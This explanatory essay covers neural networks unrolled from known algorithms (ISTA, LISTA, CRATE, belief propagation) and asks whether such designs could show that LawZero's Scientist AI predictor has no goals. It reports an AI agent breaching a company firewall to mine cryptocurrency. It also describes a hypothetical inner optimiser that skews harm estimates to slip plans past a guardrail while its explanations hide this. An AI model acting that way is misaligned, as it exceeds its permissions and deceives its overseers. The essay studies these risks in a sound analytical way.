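# Neural networks built to follow a known inference algorithm, and whether they can be shown to have no goals

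## The question: can a predictor's design show that it has no goals?

In most neural networks, training alone determines the steps from input to output. A smaller family of networks is built to follow an algorithm that mathematicians already understand. Each layer corresponds to one step of the algorithm, and training sets only the quantities that the algorithm leaves open. Engineers use these networks to reconstruct medical images, correct errors in radio signals and run textbook procedures on graphs.

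The same networks are relevant to AI safety. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, wants to build a system that is very good at prediction and has no goals. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build it. LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic backers and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. If an inspector could see that such a system runs only a known procedure for computing probabilities, that would be a strong reason to believe it has no goals, but it is much less clear that anyone could establish this by inspection.

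### Networks, weights and training

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights. The input, such as a photograph or a sentence, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple fixed function to each sum. The results form the next layer's input. Large models have many layers and billions of weights.

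The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless. For each training example, a computer measures how far the output is from the target as a single number, called the loss. It then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and adjusts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. After enough repetitions the outputs are good, but no person chose any of the weights, and the finished network comes with no description of the calculation it performs. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors*, an essay on unintended goals in AI, describes the result as more like a trained animal than software written to a specification.

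### Posteriors, and why a network has to approximate them

LawZero's target for its predictor is a Bayesian posterior, the probability of a hypothesis once the evidence is in. Bayes' rule gives it as

$$P(\text{hypothesis} \mid \text{evidence}) \propto P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{hypothesis}) \times P(\text{hypothesis}),$$

where the last factor, the prior, is the probability before the evidence. Suppose it rains on 20 nights in 100, that rain leaves the grass wet nine times in ten, and that the grass is wet anyway after 15% of dry nights. Then 18 rainy nights and 12 dry ones end in wet grass, and the posterior probability of rain, given wet grass, is 18 in 30, or 60%.

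That sum was easy only because the 15% was given. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), the paper that first set out the Scientist AI proposal at length, illustrates the difficulty with wet grass. Inferring wet grass from rain is simple, but inferring rain from wet grass means adding up every other way the grass could have become wet, such as snow, sleet or a sprinkler, and all their combinations. With 30 yes-or-no circumstances left unstated, there are more than a billion combinations, and each further circumstance doubles the number. Belief propagation, which passes messages between a problem's variables, can split the sum into small pieces when the problem has the right structure, but exact posteriors are generally infeasible to compute.

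The Scientist AI would have to do this for whole theories of how the world works. In the 2025 proposal, the prior favours short theories. Each extra bit of description halves a theory's prior probability, so ten extra bits cut it by a factor of 1,024. To answer a question, the ideal system averages the predictions of all theories, each weighted by its posterior. This averaging is meant to make the system safer. If two theories explain the data equally well and only one predicts that an action will do harm, the average still gives the harm some probability, whereas a system that had settled on one theory might miss it.

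Since nobody can compute that average, Bengio and colleagues propose training a network to approximate it. They considered the standard alternative, Markov chain Monte Carlo, which takes a long random walk through the possible explanations and records how often it visits each one. This method is slow, has to start again for each question, and can miss whole groups of explanations. Training a network does most of the computation in advance. A computer generates practice examples from the theories, the network learns from them once, and each answer then takes only a quick pass through the network. This is called amortised inference. An inference network is a network that takes evidence and a question and returns an estimate of the answer, usually a probability.

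The same paper acknowledges a drawback. Bengio and colleagues expect the theories to be interpretable, but write that the network's quick answer to a particular question "will generally remain uninterpretable". Theories are short and readable compared with the machinery that draws conclusions from them, much as the nine rules of Go fit on a page of code while strong play takes a large network. A user could ask for explanations in ever greater detail, as one might question a physicist about a hunch, but the quick answer itself would stay opaque.

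### The Scientist AI

Bengio wants a predictor of this kind because he thinks current systems go wrong by acquiring goals that nobody specified. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, his post of September 2026, traces these goals to two stages of training. Models first learn to imitate text written by people, who were pursuing goals when they wrote it. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the network so that behaviour judged good becomes more likely, and the finished system goes on acting as if the rewards were still coming. LawZero uses the term "implicit agency" for goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. It cites a case from the Chinese company Alibaba, whose researchers reported in December 2025 that one of their AI agents had opened a way out through the company firewall and diverted computing capacity to mining cryptocurrency.

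*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, LawZero's July 2026 paper by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, gives the fullest account of the alternative. A step called contextualisation rewrites most of the training text as records that someone said something. For example, a flat-earther's claim about gravity becomes the true statement that the Flat Earth Society published it. Plain factual form is reserved for direct measurements, proofs, program outputs and hypotheses whose truth the system must infer. An inference network, the Predictor, then learns to return the posterior probability of a statement in a given context. It can answer at once or with help from a second network, the Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof sketch, for the Predictor to score and average over. Ordinary code surrounds both networks and includes a guardrail that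 withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much.

Training has to be consequence-invariant, meaning that no training signal depends on the effects of deploying the predictions. The Predictor may forecast what its own answers would cause, but no update rewards it for causing one outcome rather than another.

### What LawZero means by agency

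"No goals" needs a definition, and LawZero provides one in *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview of the design. The overview breaks agency into three components, each a matter of degree.

Affordances are the actions available to a system. A bathroom scale can only display a weight, whereas a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Intelligence covers learning, memory and the ability to draw inferences. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. On this account, a classifier trained in the standard way to match the frequencies in its data has no such preference, but it gains one if an engineer makes errors on one class count double. A language model that only reproduces the statistics of its training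 text is not goal-directed either, although a prompt or further training can easily make it so.

The plan is to keep intelligence high, restrict affordances and remove goal-directedness as far as possible. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues said that eliminating any one of these three would be enough to mitigate most loss-of-control risks. Fornasiere and colleagues claim only that removing one "substantially reduces" the associated risks.

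For a predictor, goal-directedness matters most, because even a system that only outputs probabilities can affect the world through people who act on them. An election forecast, for example, can change how people vote. Having such effects does not make the forecaster an agent. The dispute is about non-agency, which here means that nothing selects the system's outputs for the outcomes they bring about.

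### The worry that explanations do not remove

A freshly initialised network has random weights and no coherent goals. The exact posterior, the ideal that training aims for, has no goals either, because the data and the prior fix it completely. Fornasiere and colleagues see the difficulty in between, where the network may pick up goals during training. With finite computing power, training always stops before it reaches the exact posterior.

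The Predictor might acquire an inner optimiser, a search process inside the trained network that selects among possibilities according to its own objective. Such a Predictor could answer almost every question well but slightly underestimate harm only when a low estimate would let a particular plan past the guardrail. Its written explanations might not reveal this. In the July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues concede that representations never put into words could encode beliefs that the Explainer cannot express, and that an optimiser in the weights could produce generally coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety.

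Their reply is that such an optimiser must either show signs of agency in explanations that people can audit or make coordinated errors across many questions. They then bound the probability that training produces a network that makes such coordinated errors, under assumptions that they defend informally. The reply does not depend on reading the weights. The paper formally defines a Predictor as a function from questions to probabilities, so two networks that always give the same answers count as one Predictor, whatever goes on inside them. This definition is reasonable for a theorem about deployed behaviour, but it does not help anyone who wants to check for goals by inspecting the network.

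### Two ways to know what a network computes

Researchers can look for goals in a network after it has been trained. They start with an unstructured network, one whose design prescribes no particular algorithm, such as the standard transformer behind today's language models. They record the numbers inside it as it runs, guess what some of them represent, and test the guess by altering those numbers and watching the output. This can establish a good deal about particular parts of the network. But it is a poor way to show that the network contains no inner optimiser, because an analyst who finds none may have looked in the wrong place or may not know what one would look like.

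The other way is to decide the procedure in advance. For example, an ancient method finds the square root of 2 by starting with a guess of 1 and repeatedly replacing it with the average of the guess and 2 divided by the guess. The guesses are 1, 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142. If a network had three layers that each performed one of these steps, anyone who inspected the second layer would know that its output should be 1.4167, and why. An unstructured network trained on a list of numbers and their square roots might give equally good answers, but nobody could predict what its second layer would contain.

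A network with nothing to learn is just the old method in a new notation. Suppose the engineer instead lets training choose how much each half of the average counts, hoping to get close to the answer in fewer steps. The second layer may then hold a different number, so the engineer has to check how far the original description still fits.

LawZero's published design specifies that the Predictor should output the posterior, but leaves how the network computes it to training. The nearest thing to a prescribed procedure is the requirement that reasoning pass through explicit causal statements, which Fornasiere and colleagues expect to make goals "harder to hide". But the network that scores those statements is also trained, and the design doesn't specify its inner steps, so prescribing them would be an addition to LawZero's case.

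### The argument in four premises

Put as an argument, the addition looks like this:

1. The architecture prescribes a known procedure for computing the answer.
2. The trained network still carries out that procedure.
3. A network that carries it out selects no output for its effects.
4. Such a network can be capable enough to be useful.

The first three together would establish non-agency. The fourth decides whether anyone should care, since a pocket calculator has no goals either.

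We can check Premise 1 mathematically from the design, without a trained network, by writing out the algorithm and the layers and confirming that they match. It matters which parts the algorithm fixes and which it leaves to training, because a match means little if each step in the design is a large network that could compute almost anything.

Evidence for premise 2 must come from experiments on trained networks or from proofs that cover every value the weights could take. Correct answers are not enough, since different procedures can give the same answers to every question in a test. The relevant experiments compare the network's intermediate states with those of the algorithm, or change an intermediate state and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm.

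Premise 3 concerns the procedure itself, which can be known without being harmless. A chess engine's search is published and thoroughly understood, and it picks moves because they lead to winning. Premise 3 therefore needs an argument that the prescribed algorithm computes a probability without taking into account the effects of someone hearing it, and that the learned parts don't introduce this dependence. The questions put to the predictor also matter. Bengio and colleagues point out that a program could repeatedly ask a goal-free predictor what an agent would do to reach some goal, and then take that action. The whole system would be an agent even if premise 3 held for the predictor.

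The evidence for premise 4 is measured performance against unstructured networks on the same tasks. The level of performance needed depends on the job. LawZero first intends to use the system as a guardrail, which the 2025 proposal requires to be at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards. Commercial demand also matters. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Bengio, said that until recently the biggest practical objection to the Scientist AI was that the world wants agents and this is not one. Bengio now believes that the same honest predictor can be the basis of a capable agent. The July 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues proposes putting any agency the system needs into explicit, auditable code outside the Predictor, but leaves the design of such an agent to later work.

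The evidence for premises 2 and 4 also has to come from the same network. Each quantity that a designer leaves to training may improve the predictions, but it also adds a place where the network can depart from its algorithm. The argument fails for a network that follows its algorithm but predicts badly, and for one that predicts very well but has departed from its algorithm, even though each supports one of the two premises.

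## Unrolled networks: turning an iterative algorithm into layers

Unrolling is the most direct way to build a network around a known procedure. An engineer chooses how many times an algorithm repeats its step and makes each repetition a layer, as in the three-layer network for square roots. Most of the theory of these networks comes from sparse recovery, a problem whose standard algorithm can be written in one line.

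### Sparse recovery and ISTA

Suppose an instrument measures an unknown signal $s$, a list of numbers of which most are zero. The measurement is $x = Hs$ plus some noise, where $H$ is a known matrix. In image sharpening, for example, $x$ is a blurry picture, $s$ describes the sharp one, and $H$ does the blurring. There are usually fewer measurements than unknowns, so infinitely many signals fit the data, and the method has to favour those with few nonzero entries. A common way to do this is to look for the $s$ that minimises

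$$\tfrac12\|x-Hs\|_2^2+\rho\|s\|_1 .$$

The first term measures how poorly $s$ fits the measurement. The second adds up the absolute values of the entries and multiplies the sum by a chosen number $\rho$, so a larger $\rho$ gives a sparser answer. This objective is called the LASSO. Counting the nonzero entries would express sparsity more directly, but finding the minimum would then require searching through combinations of entries. The LASSO is convex, so an algorithm that keeps reducing it cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not the global minimum.

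The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, or ISTA, minimises the LASSO by repeating

$$s \leftarrow T_{\mu\rho}\big(s+\mu H^{\top}(x-Hs)\big).$$

The residual $x-Hs$ is the part of the measurement that the current estimate does not explain. Multiplying it by $H^{\top}$ turns it into a correction for each entry of $s$, and the step size $\mu$ scales that correction. The soft-thresholding function $T_{\mu\rho}$ then moves each entry towards zero by $\mu\rho$, or sets it to zero if it is already within $\mu\rho$ of zero. ISTA always converges to the minimum if $\mu$ is at most $1/L$, where $L$ is the largest eigenvalue of $H^{\top}H$.

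A case with two unknowns can be worked by hand. Let the columns of $H$ be $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, with $x = (1, 0)$, $\rho = 0.1$ and $\mu = 0.5$. Here $L$ is 1.6, so step sizes up to 0.625 are safe. The measurement equals the first column, so $s = (1, 0)$ is the obvious explanation, but because the columns are not orthogonal, ISTA at first also gives the second column a nonzero coefficient.

The estimate starts at zero, so the residual is $x$ itself and $H^{\top}x = (1, 0.6)$. Half of that is $(0.5, 0.3)$, and shrinking each entry by 0.05 leaves $(0.45, 0.25)$. The residual is now $(0.4, -0.2)$, so the correction is half of $(0.4, 0.08)$. Adding it to the estimate and shrinking again gives $(0.60, 0.24)$. The first entry keeps rising, and the second keeps falling until it drops below the threshold at the tenth step and becomes exactly zero. After that, the first entry's distance from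 0.9 halves with each step.

The minimum is therefore $(0.9, 0)$, not $(1, 0)$. Because of the penalty, $(1, 0)$ scores 0.1 even though it fits the data perfectly, while $(0.9, 0)$ fits slightly worse and scores 0.095. The LASSO picks out the right entry but underestimates its size.

### From ISTA to LISTA

Multiplying out the bracket in the ISTA step gives

$$s \leftarrow T_{\theta}(W_1x+W_2s), \qquad W_1=\mu H^{\top},\quad W_2=I-\mu H^{\top}H,\quad \theta=\mu\rho ,$$

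where $I$ is the identity matrix. This is a neural network layer, with soft thresholding as its fixed function. The only unusual feature is that every layer receives the measurement $x$ as well as the previous layer's output. In the example,

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0.3&0.4\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.3\\-0.3&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad \theta=0.05 .$$

Ten such layers compute exactly ten steps of ISTA. Premise 1, that the architecture prescribes a known procedure, holds here by simple algebra.

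In 2010 Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun proposed learning $W_1$, $W_2$ and $\theta$ through training, with values that can differ between layers. They called the result learned ISTA, or LISTA. *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) reports that trained networks of 10 to 20 layers match ISTA's accuracy with ten to a hundred times fewer steps, on new signals of the kind they trained on.

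A network can save many steps by using a different threshold for each entry. In the worked example, suppose a single layer has step size 1 and thresholds of 0.1 and 0.6 for the two entries. Starting from zero, the layer computes $H^{\top}x = (1, 0.6)$, subtracts the thresholds and returns $(0.9, 0)$. This is the exact answer, reached in one step, whereas ISTA needed ten steps just to remove the second entry.

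But those thresholds belong to a different objective. With step size 1, ISTA would use a threshold of 0.1 for both entries. A threshold of 0.6 on the second is correct only for the objective

$$\tfrac12\|x-Hs\|_2^2+0.1|s_1|+0.6|s_2| ,$$

which penalises the second entry six times as heavily. For $x = (1, 0)$ the two objectives happen to have the same minimum, so the output gives no sign of the change. For $x = (0.6, 0.8)$, which is the second column, they come apart. The LASSO's answer is $(0, 0.9)$, and the fast layer returns $(0.5, 0.4)$. Adding more layers of the same kind would not repair this, because they settle at about $(0.41, 0.16)$, the minimum of the altered objective.

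If the training data contained only signals like the first, training would favor the altered thresholds, and a test on similar data would not reveal the fault. An inspector who knew the design could still find it by reading two numbers. This is an advantage over an unstructured network, but it depends on there being only two numbers to read.

### Four designs, from least to most freedom

Shlezinger, Segarra and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Unfolding*, sort unrolled networks into four designs by how much they leave to training. They distinguish an algorithm's step sizes from quantities such as $H$ and $\rho$, which define the problem. Step sizes affect how fast the algorithm reaches an answer, but usually not what the answer is if it runs for long enough. Before an iterative algorithm is unrolled, a person can say what each step does, and the same code works for a new $H$ or a longer signal.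 How far an unrolled network keeps these useful properties depends on its design.

| What training sets | What a step can be read as | After a change of $H$ or $\rho$ | After a change of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step sizes | A step of the original algorithm | Works as it is | Works as it is |
| The objective's parameters as well | A step on a learned objective | Needs some retraining | Needs retraining |
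| A correction added to each step | The original step plus a network's output | Works unless the change is large | Usually needs retraining |
| A small network inside each step | Only the quantities passed between steps | Needs retraining | Needs retraining |

Learning the step sizes changes the algorithm least. Shlezinger and colleagues give the example of a base station that must quickly recompute how to aim its signals as conditions change. Training finds the step sizes that give the best result in a fixed number of steps, and the same values often work for a station with a different number of antennas.

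Even this design does not guarantee that the network reaches the algorithm's solution. Nagahisa, Hayakawa and Iiguni (2025), in *Loss Function Design for Deep Unfolded Sparse Signal Recovery*, unrolled ISTA into 120 layers and learned only the 120 step sizes, for signals with 300 entries and 210 measurements. When the loss was the LASSO objective itself, the network reached nearly the same solution as ISTA in fewer steps. When the loss was the distance from the true signal, the network recovered signals more accurately than ISTA but did not minimise the LASSO objective, even though every layer was still an ISTA step. The step sizes learned with this second loss were large for about 20 layers and small afterwards, which presumably let the network stop near the true signal before the penalty had fully shrunk the estimate.

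LISTA belongs to the second design, which also learns the parameters of the objective. Each layer can be read as a step towards the minimum of some objective, but that objective may differ from layer to layer. Shlezinger and colleagues describe this interpretability as "structural here rather than global", and note that the layers' objectives may be unrelated to the original problem. An inspector therefore knows the general form of each step in advance, but has to infer from the trained weights what the steps jointly work towards.

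The third design keeps the original step and adds a learned correction to its result. One such network divides transmission power among pairs of radios that interfere with each other. The classical algorithm computes a weight for each pair from a short formula. The unrolled version multiplies that weight by one number and adds another. Both numbers come from graph neural networks, which update a vector at each node of a graph using its neighbours' messages. The network runs the classical algorithm if the multiplier is one and the added number is zero, but the classical weight has no effect if the multiplier is zero. The formula's presence in the design is therefore little evidence of how the trained network behaves unless the size of the corrections is measured on real inputs.

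The last design replaces the calculation inside each step with a small network and keeps only the flow of information between steps. Shlezinger and colleagues' example is DeepSIC, which works out which symbols several users sent at the same time over a shared radio channel. The classical method keeps a probability for each possible value of each symbol, subtracts the interference expected from the other users, and updates the probabilities. It assumes that the signals add up linearly with Gaussian noise. DeepSIC learns the update from data, so it can also handle channels where these assumptions fail.

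Shlezinger and colleagues argue that the quantities passed between steps keep their meaning as gradually improving estimates. The architecture guarantees only that these quantities are between zero and one and sum to one, so whether they estimate the symbols depends on the training. DeepSIC's designers trained each step against the correct symbols before moving on to the next, which ties the intermediate values to the symbols. Training that scores only the final output would allow the intermediate values to carry any information that helps produce that output.

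Freer designs do not always perform better. Shlezinger and colleagues compared all four on one problem, splitting a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix into a simple background and a sparse remainder. Each network had ten layers, whereas the original algorithm took more than 100,000 steps to converge. The network with learned step sizes and thresholds had 30 trainable numbers, the one with corrections about three million, and the one with small networks inside about ten million. All four reached roughly the same error when given a correct description of the problem. When the description was noisy, the network with learned objective parameters did clearly best.

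Signal engineers often know $H$ quite accurately because they built the instrument. Nobody has a comparable description of the world, so LawZero would face the case in which extra freedom helps if it built a general predictor this way.

### What the convergence theory says

An unrolled network converges if its output approaches some target as layers are added. In sparse recovery, the target can be either the true signal, which is $(1, 0)$ in the example, or the LASSO minimum, which is $(0.9, 0)$. Researchers have proved theorems about both, with different conditions on the weights for each target.

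Chen and colleagues took the true signal as the target. Suppose there is no noise and a LISTA network has already found the true signal $s^*$, so that $x = Hs^*$. The next layer computes $T_\theta\big((W_1H+W_2)s^*\big)$. To leave every sparse signal unchanged, it needs

$$W_2=I-W_1H \qquad\text{and}\qquad \theta=0 ,$$

since any positive threshold would shrink the answer. Chen and colleagues proved that every LISTA network that converges to the true signal, for all sufficiently sparse signals of bounded size, must approach both conditions as it gets deeper, provided that $W_2$ stays bounded. They then trained an ordinary 16-layer LISTA with 250 measurements and 500 unknowns. Nothing in the design imposed the two conditions, and the trained weights moved towards both.

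Engineers can also build the first condition in from the start, which is called coupling. The layer becomes

$$s \leftarrow T_{\theta}\big(s+W_1(x-Hs)\big).$$

Coupling removes two thirds of the weights, since a layer of that size has 125,000 in $W_1$ and 250,000 in $W_2$. It did not reduce accuracy in the experiments, and the intermediate layers gave better estimates than without it. It also makes the network easier to interpret. In plain LISTA, the matrix $H$ need not appear anywhere, and $W_2$ could be almost any matrix. A coupled layer always computes the real residual, and $W_1$ only determines how the residual is turned into a correction. If the current estimate explains the measurement completely, the correction is zero whatever the value of $W_1$. Premise 2 depends on guarantees like this, which hold for all values of the weights, but this one covers only a small part of what the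 layer does.

Coupled networks can also be much faster than ISTA. In general ISTA's error falls in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ steps. Chen and colleagues proved that, for signals that are sparse enough, weights exist for which a coupled network's error after $t$ layers is at most

$$kB\,e^{-ct}+C\sigma ,$$

where $k$ is the largest number of nonzero entries, $B$ bounds their size, $\sigma$ bounds the noise, and $c$ and $C$ are constants. The first term shrinks by the same factor with every layer, and the noise sets a floor. They attribute the speed to the thresholds. With a single fixed $\rho$, ISTA can go quickly to an inaccurate answer if $\rho$ is large or slowly to an accurate one if $\rho$ is small. A trained network can start with large thresholds and reduce them, which amounts to changing $\rho$ at each layer. So the network is fast because it does not minimise one fixed objective.

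The lecture notes *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (Melnyk and Neumayer, 2026) give an explicit condition for this kind of result. Each column of $H$ gets a filter that responds to that column with strength 1 and to all others as weakly as possible, and $m$ is the strongest response of any filter to a wrong column. The theorem covers signals with at most $k$ nonzero entries if $(2k-1)m<1$. When $m$ is 0.1, for example, it allows at most five nonzero entries, however long the signal is. Under this condition the network never puts a nonzero value where the true signal has a zero. But the thresholds in the proof depend on the worst error over all possible signals, which nobody can compute explicitly. The theorem shows that good thresholds exist, and training still has to search for them.

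The same analysis shows that $W_1$ need not be learned either. A variant called ALISTA computes one matrix from $H$ before training and learns only a step size and a threshold for each layer. A 16-layer network has 32 learned numbers instead of about six million, and Melnyk and Neumayer report that it recovers signals as well as LISTA. Shlezinger and colleagues add that no LISTA network can shrink the error faster than by a constant factor per layer, but a version of ALISTA with momentum and settings that adapt to each input can.

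The theory gives a different result for networks that aim at the LASSO minimum. In *Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding*, Ablin, Moreau and colleagues (2019) proved that the only coupled layers that leave every LASSO solution unchanged are ISTA steps with some step size. The fast layer from the worked example does not meet this condition. Given $x = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the correct answer $(0, 0.9)$, it moves the estimate to $(0, 0.4)$. They also showed that if the weights of a coupled LISTA network converge with depth and its outputs converge to LASSO solutions, its deep layers must approach ISTA steps. They observed this in a trained 40-layer network. ALISTA's precomputed matrix does not match $H$ in the required way, so ALISTA cannot converge to the LASSO solution.

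This theorem is the closest thing in the field to a proof of premise 2. It shows that a network that achieves a certain result must be running the algorithm. However, it applies only if the network solves the original problem for all inputs in a specified set, which training on true signals does not encourage. It also does not cover the early layers. Practical networks have 10 to 20 layers and owe their speed to the first few, so the theorem leaves out most of what they do. Melnyk and Neumayer make the general point that when each step has separate parameters, the unrolled network can no longer be read as optimising one fixed loss.

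Most of these theorems also don't show that training will find the good weights. Shlezinger and colleagues say this explicitly and describe such guarantees as scarce. One exception they report is a result by Karan and colleagues for approximate message passing, a relative of ISTA. Their network keeps the algorithm's matrices fixed and learns only the function that denoises each entry, which plays the role of soft thresholding in ISTA. If the signal's entries are statistically independent, training brings the error as close as desired to that of the same algorithm using the exact posterior mean, the average of an entry's possible values weighted by their posterior probability. This is much closer to what LawZero wants than a LASSO solution is, but it depends heavily on independence, and the facts that a general predictor has to reason about are not independent of each other.

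### CRATE: a transformer derived by unrolling

Sparse recovery is a narrow task, and LISTA looks little like the networks behind current AI systems. In *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tried to address both limitations by deriving a network close to a transformer, called CRATE (coding rate transformer), from an objective.

A transformer that processes images cuts each picture into patches and represents each patch as a vector, called a token. Every layer has two parts. Attention updates each token using the others, giving more weight to those that are relevant to it. A small network called a multilayer perceptron then processes each token separately. Engineers arrived at this arrangement by experiment. Yu and colleagues instead began by asking what a good set of tokens would look like. Their answer was that the tokens should fall into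 a few groups, each lying near its own low-dimensional subspace (a line or plane, for example, inside a space of many dimensions), and that most entries of each token should be zero. If the tokens are the columns of a matrix $Z$, the objective is to maximise

$$R(Z)-R^{c}(Z;U)-\lambda\|Z\|_0 ,$$

which they call sparse rate reduction.

The coding rate $R(Z)$ estimates how much information it takes to record all the tokens to a given precision $\epsilon$, treating them as one cloud of points. For $N$ tokens with $d$ entries each,

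$$R(Z)=\tfrac12\log\det\Big(I+\tfrac{d}{N\epsilon^2}ZZ^{\top}\Big).$$

It is large when the tokens spread out in many directions. $R^{c}(Z;U)$ is the corresponding rate when the tokens are recorded group by group. It is the sum of the rates for the tokens' projections onto each of the subspaces, whose directions are stored in the matrices $U_1,\dots,U_K$. The last term counts nonzero entries, with a weight $\lambda$. The objective is therefore high when the tokens are varied as a whole, compact within each group, and sparse.

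A small example with two tokens of two entries each shows how the terms behave. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 1 and the two subspaces are the horizontal and vertical axes. If both tokens are $(1, 0)$, then $R$ is 0.55 and $R^{c}$ is 0.35, a difference of 0.20. If the tokens are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, then $R$ is 0.69 and $R^{c}$ is 0.41, and the difference rises to 0.29. Rotating the second pair by 45 degrees leaves both rates the same but doubles the number of nonzero entries from two to four, so the pair on the axes scores better on the sparsity term.

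Each CRATE layer improves this objective in two steps. The first reduces $R^{c}$ by moving the tokens a little way down its gradient, and this step becomes attention. The exact gradient contains the inverse of a large matrix. Yu and colleagues replace it with an approximation in which each token draws only on tokens similar to it. For one subspace, the result is

$$(U_k^{\top}Z)\,\mathrm{softmax}\big((U_k^{\top}Z)^{\top}(U_k^{\top}Z)\big).$$

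The product inside the softmax compares every pair of tokens within the subspace, and the softmax turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one. An ordinary attention head does the same with separately learned query, key and value matrices. CRATE uses the same matrix, $U_k^{\top}$, for all three, so each head corresponds to one subspace.

The second step deals with the other two terms and takes the place of the multilayer perceptron. Working with $R$ directly would again require a costly matrix inverse, so Yu and colleagues assume a square matrix $D$, called a dictionary, whose columns barely overlap. Rewriting the tokens as combinations of these columns leaves $R$ almost unchanged, and what remains is to make the combinations sparse. That is a LASSO problem with $D$ in the role of $H$. Writing $Z'$ for the output of the attention step, the layer performs one step of ISTA with step size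 $\eta$:

$$Z \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}\big(Z'+\eta D^{\top}(Z'-DZ')-\eta\lambda\big).$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. It replaces soft thresholding because Yu and colleagues also require the entries not to be negative.

The derivation explains why a transformer might have these two parts in this order and gives every matrix in the network a stated role. Premise 1 holds less firmly here than for ISTA. An ISTA layer rewrites the ISTA step exactly, but CRATE replaces one gradient with an approximation, holds one term roughly constant instead of increasing it, and replaces the count of nonzero entries with a sum of absolute values. The derived attention step also scales the old tokens down slightly before adding the new ones, and the network omits this scaling. Each change is reasonable, but together they mean the design alone does not guarantee that a layer improves the objective.

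The same group has extended the approach. A longer paper with the same title, *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023), adds a decoder that runs the process in reverse. A textbook by Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), derives a causal version for sequences such as text, in which each token can draw only on those before it, as in ordinary language models.

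The matrices are then learned in training. Each layer learns its own subspaces and its own dictionary, which is why Shlezinger and colleagues class CRATE with LISTA among the networks that learn their objective. Successive layers therefore work on different versions of sparse rate reduction. The training loss does not include any of these versions. Yu and colleagues trained CRATE to name the object in a photograph, and the weights changed in whatever way made the names more accurate. Only measurements on the trained network can show whether its layers still compress and sparsify the tokens as designed.

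## Networks that perform belief propagation

Sparse recovery estimates a signal, but LawZero wants the probability that a statement is true. Belief propagation is the best-known algorithm that computes probabilities by repeating a simple step. Judea Pearl introduced it in the 1980s, and it now corrects errors in Wi-Fi and 5G signals. Several groups have built networks around it. One design has a guarantee that holds for every value of its weights, although the guarantee covers less than it first appears to.

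### Factor graphs and messages

A factor graph breaks a probability distribution over many variables into factors, each of which scores the combinations of a few variables. The probability of a complete assignment $\mathbf{x}$ is the product of the scores, divided by a constant:

$$p(\mathbf{x})=\frac1Z\prod_a f_a(\mathbf{x}_a).$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_a$ stands for the variables that factor $a$ scores. The constant $Z$, called the partition function, is the sum of that product over all assignments. In the diagram, every variable and every factor is a node, and a line joins each factor to the variables it scores.

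Belief propagation avoids the sum over all assignments by passing messages along these lines. A message is a list with one number for each state of the variable at one end of the line. Variables and factors compute their messages differently:

$$m_{i\to a}(s)=\prod_{c\neq a}m_{c\to i}(s),\qquad
m_{a\to i}(s)=\sum_{\mathbf{x}_a:\,x_i=s}f_a(\mathbf{x}_a)\prod_{j\neq i}m_{j\to a}(x_j).$$

Here $s$ is one state of variable $i$. A variable's message to a factor is the product of the messages from the other factors connected to it in the diagram. A factor's message to a variable is the product of the factor's scores and the messages from its other variables, summed over all the states of those other variables. The belief about a variable is the product of all its incoming messages, rescaled to sum to one.

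In a small example, two variables, A and B, have two states each. A prior factor scores A's states 0.7 and 0.3. A link factor scores the combinations of A and B, with the row (0.9, 0.1) for A's first state and (0.2, 0.8) for its second. B is observed in its second state, so it sends the link the message (0, 1). The link picks out the second entry of each row and sends A the message (0.1, 0.8). Multiplying by the prior gives (0.07, 0.24), which sums to 0.31, so the belief that A is in its second state is 0.24/0.31, or about 0.77, the same answer Bayes' rule gives.

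Leaving out the recipient's message prevents double counting. If B is unobserved, it has no evidence to send, so its message is (1, 1) and the belief in A's second state stays at 0.30. If B instead sent back the message it had just received from A, the calculation would treat A's prior as new evidence, and the belief would drop to 0.20.

### Trees, loops and the Bethe approximation

On a tree, a graph without loops, the messages that reach a variable come from branches with no variables in common, so multiplying them is correct. The beliefs are exact once messages have crossed the tree in both directions.

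On a graph with loops, evidence can leave a variable and return by another route. *Extended Neighborhood Message Passing for Inference in Loopy Factor Graphs* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the algorithm treating incoming messages as independent, when short loops make them strongly correlated. Suppose A keeps its prior of (0.7, 0.3) and forms a triangle with B and C, where every pair has a link that scores agreement 0.9 and disagreement 0.1, and no variable is observed. The links treat both states alike, so they give no information about A's state, and the correct probability of its first state is still 0.70. Belief propagation settles on 0.90 because A's prior travels round the triangle in both directions and is counted as new evidence from B and C when it returns.

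Loops often cause smaller errors than this. In *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, Coppola (2026) ran belief propagation on 500 random graphs with one or two loops and at most six variables. It converged every time, and the average error was below 0.004 for every type of graph. The factors were random, so they seldom all reinforced one another as they do in the triangle. On larger graphs with strong links, the messages may oscillate forever, or there may be several fixed points, which are sets of messages that another step leaves unchanged.

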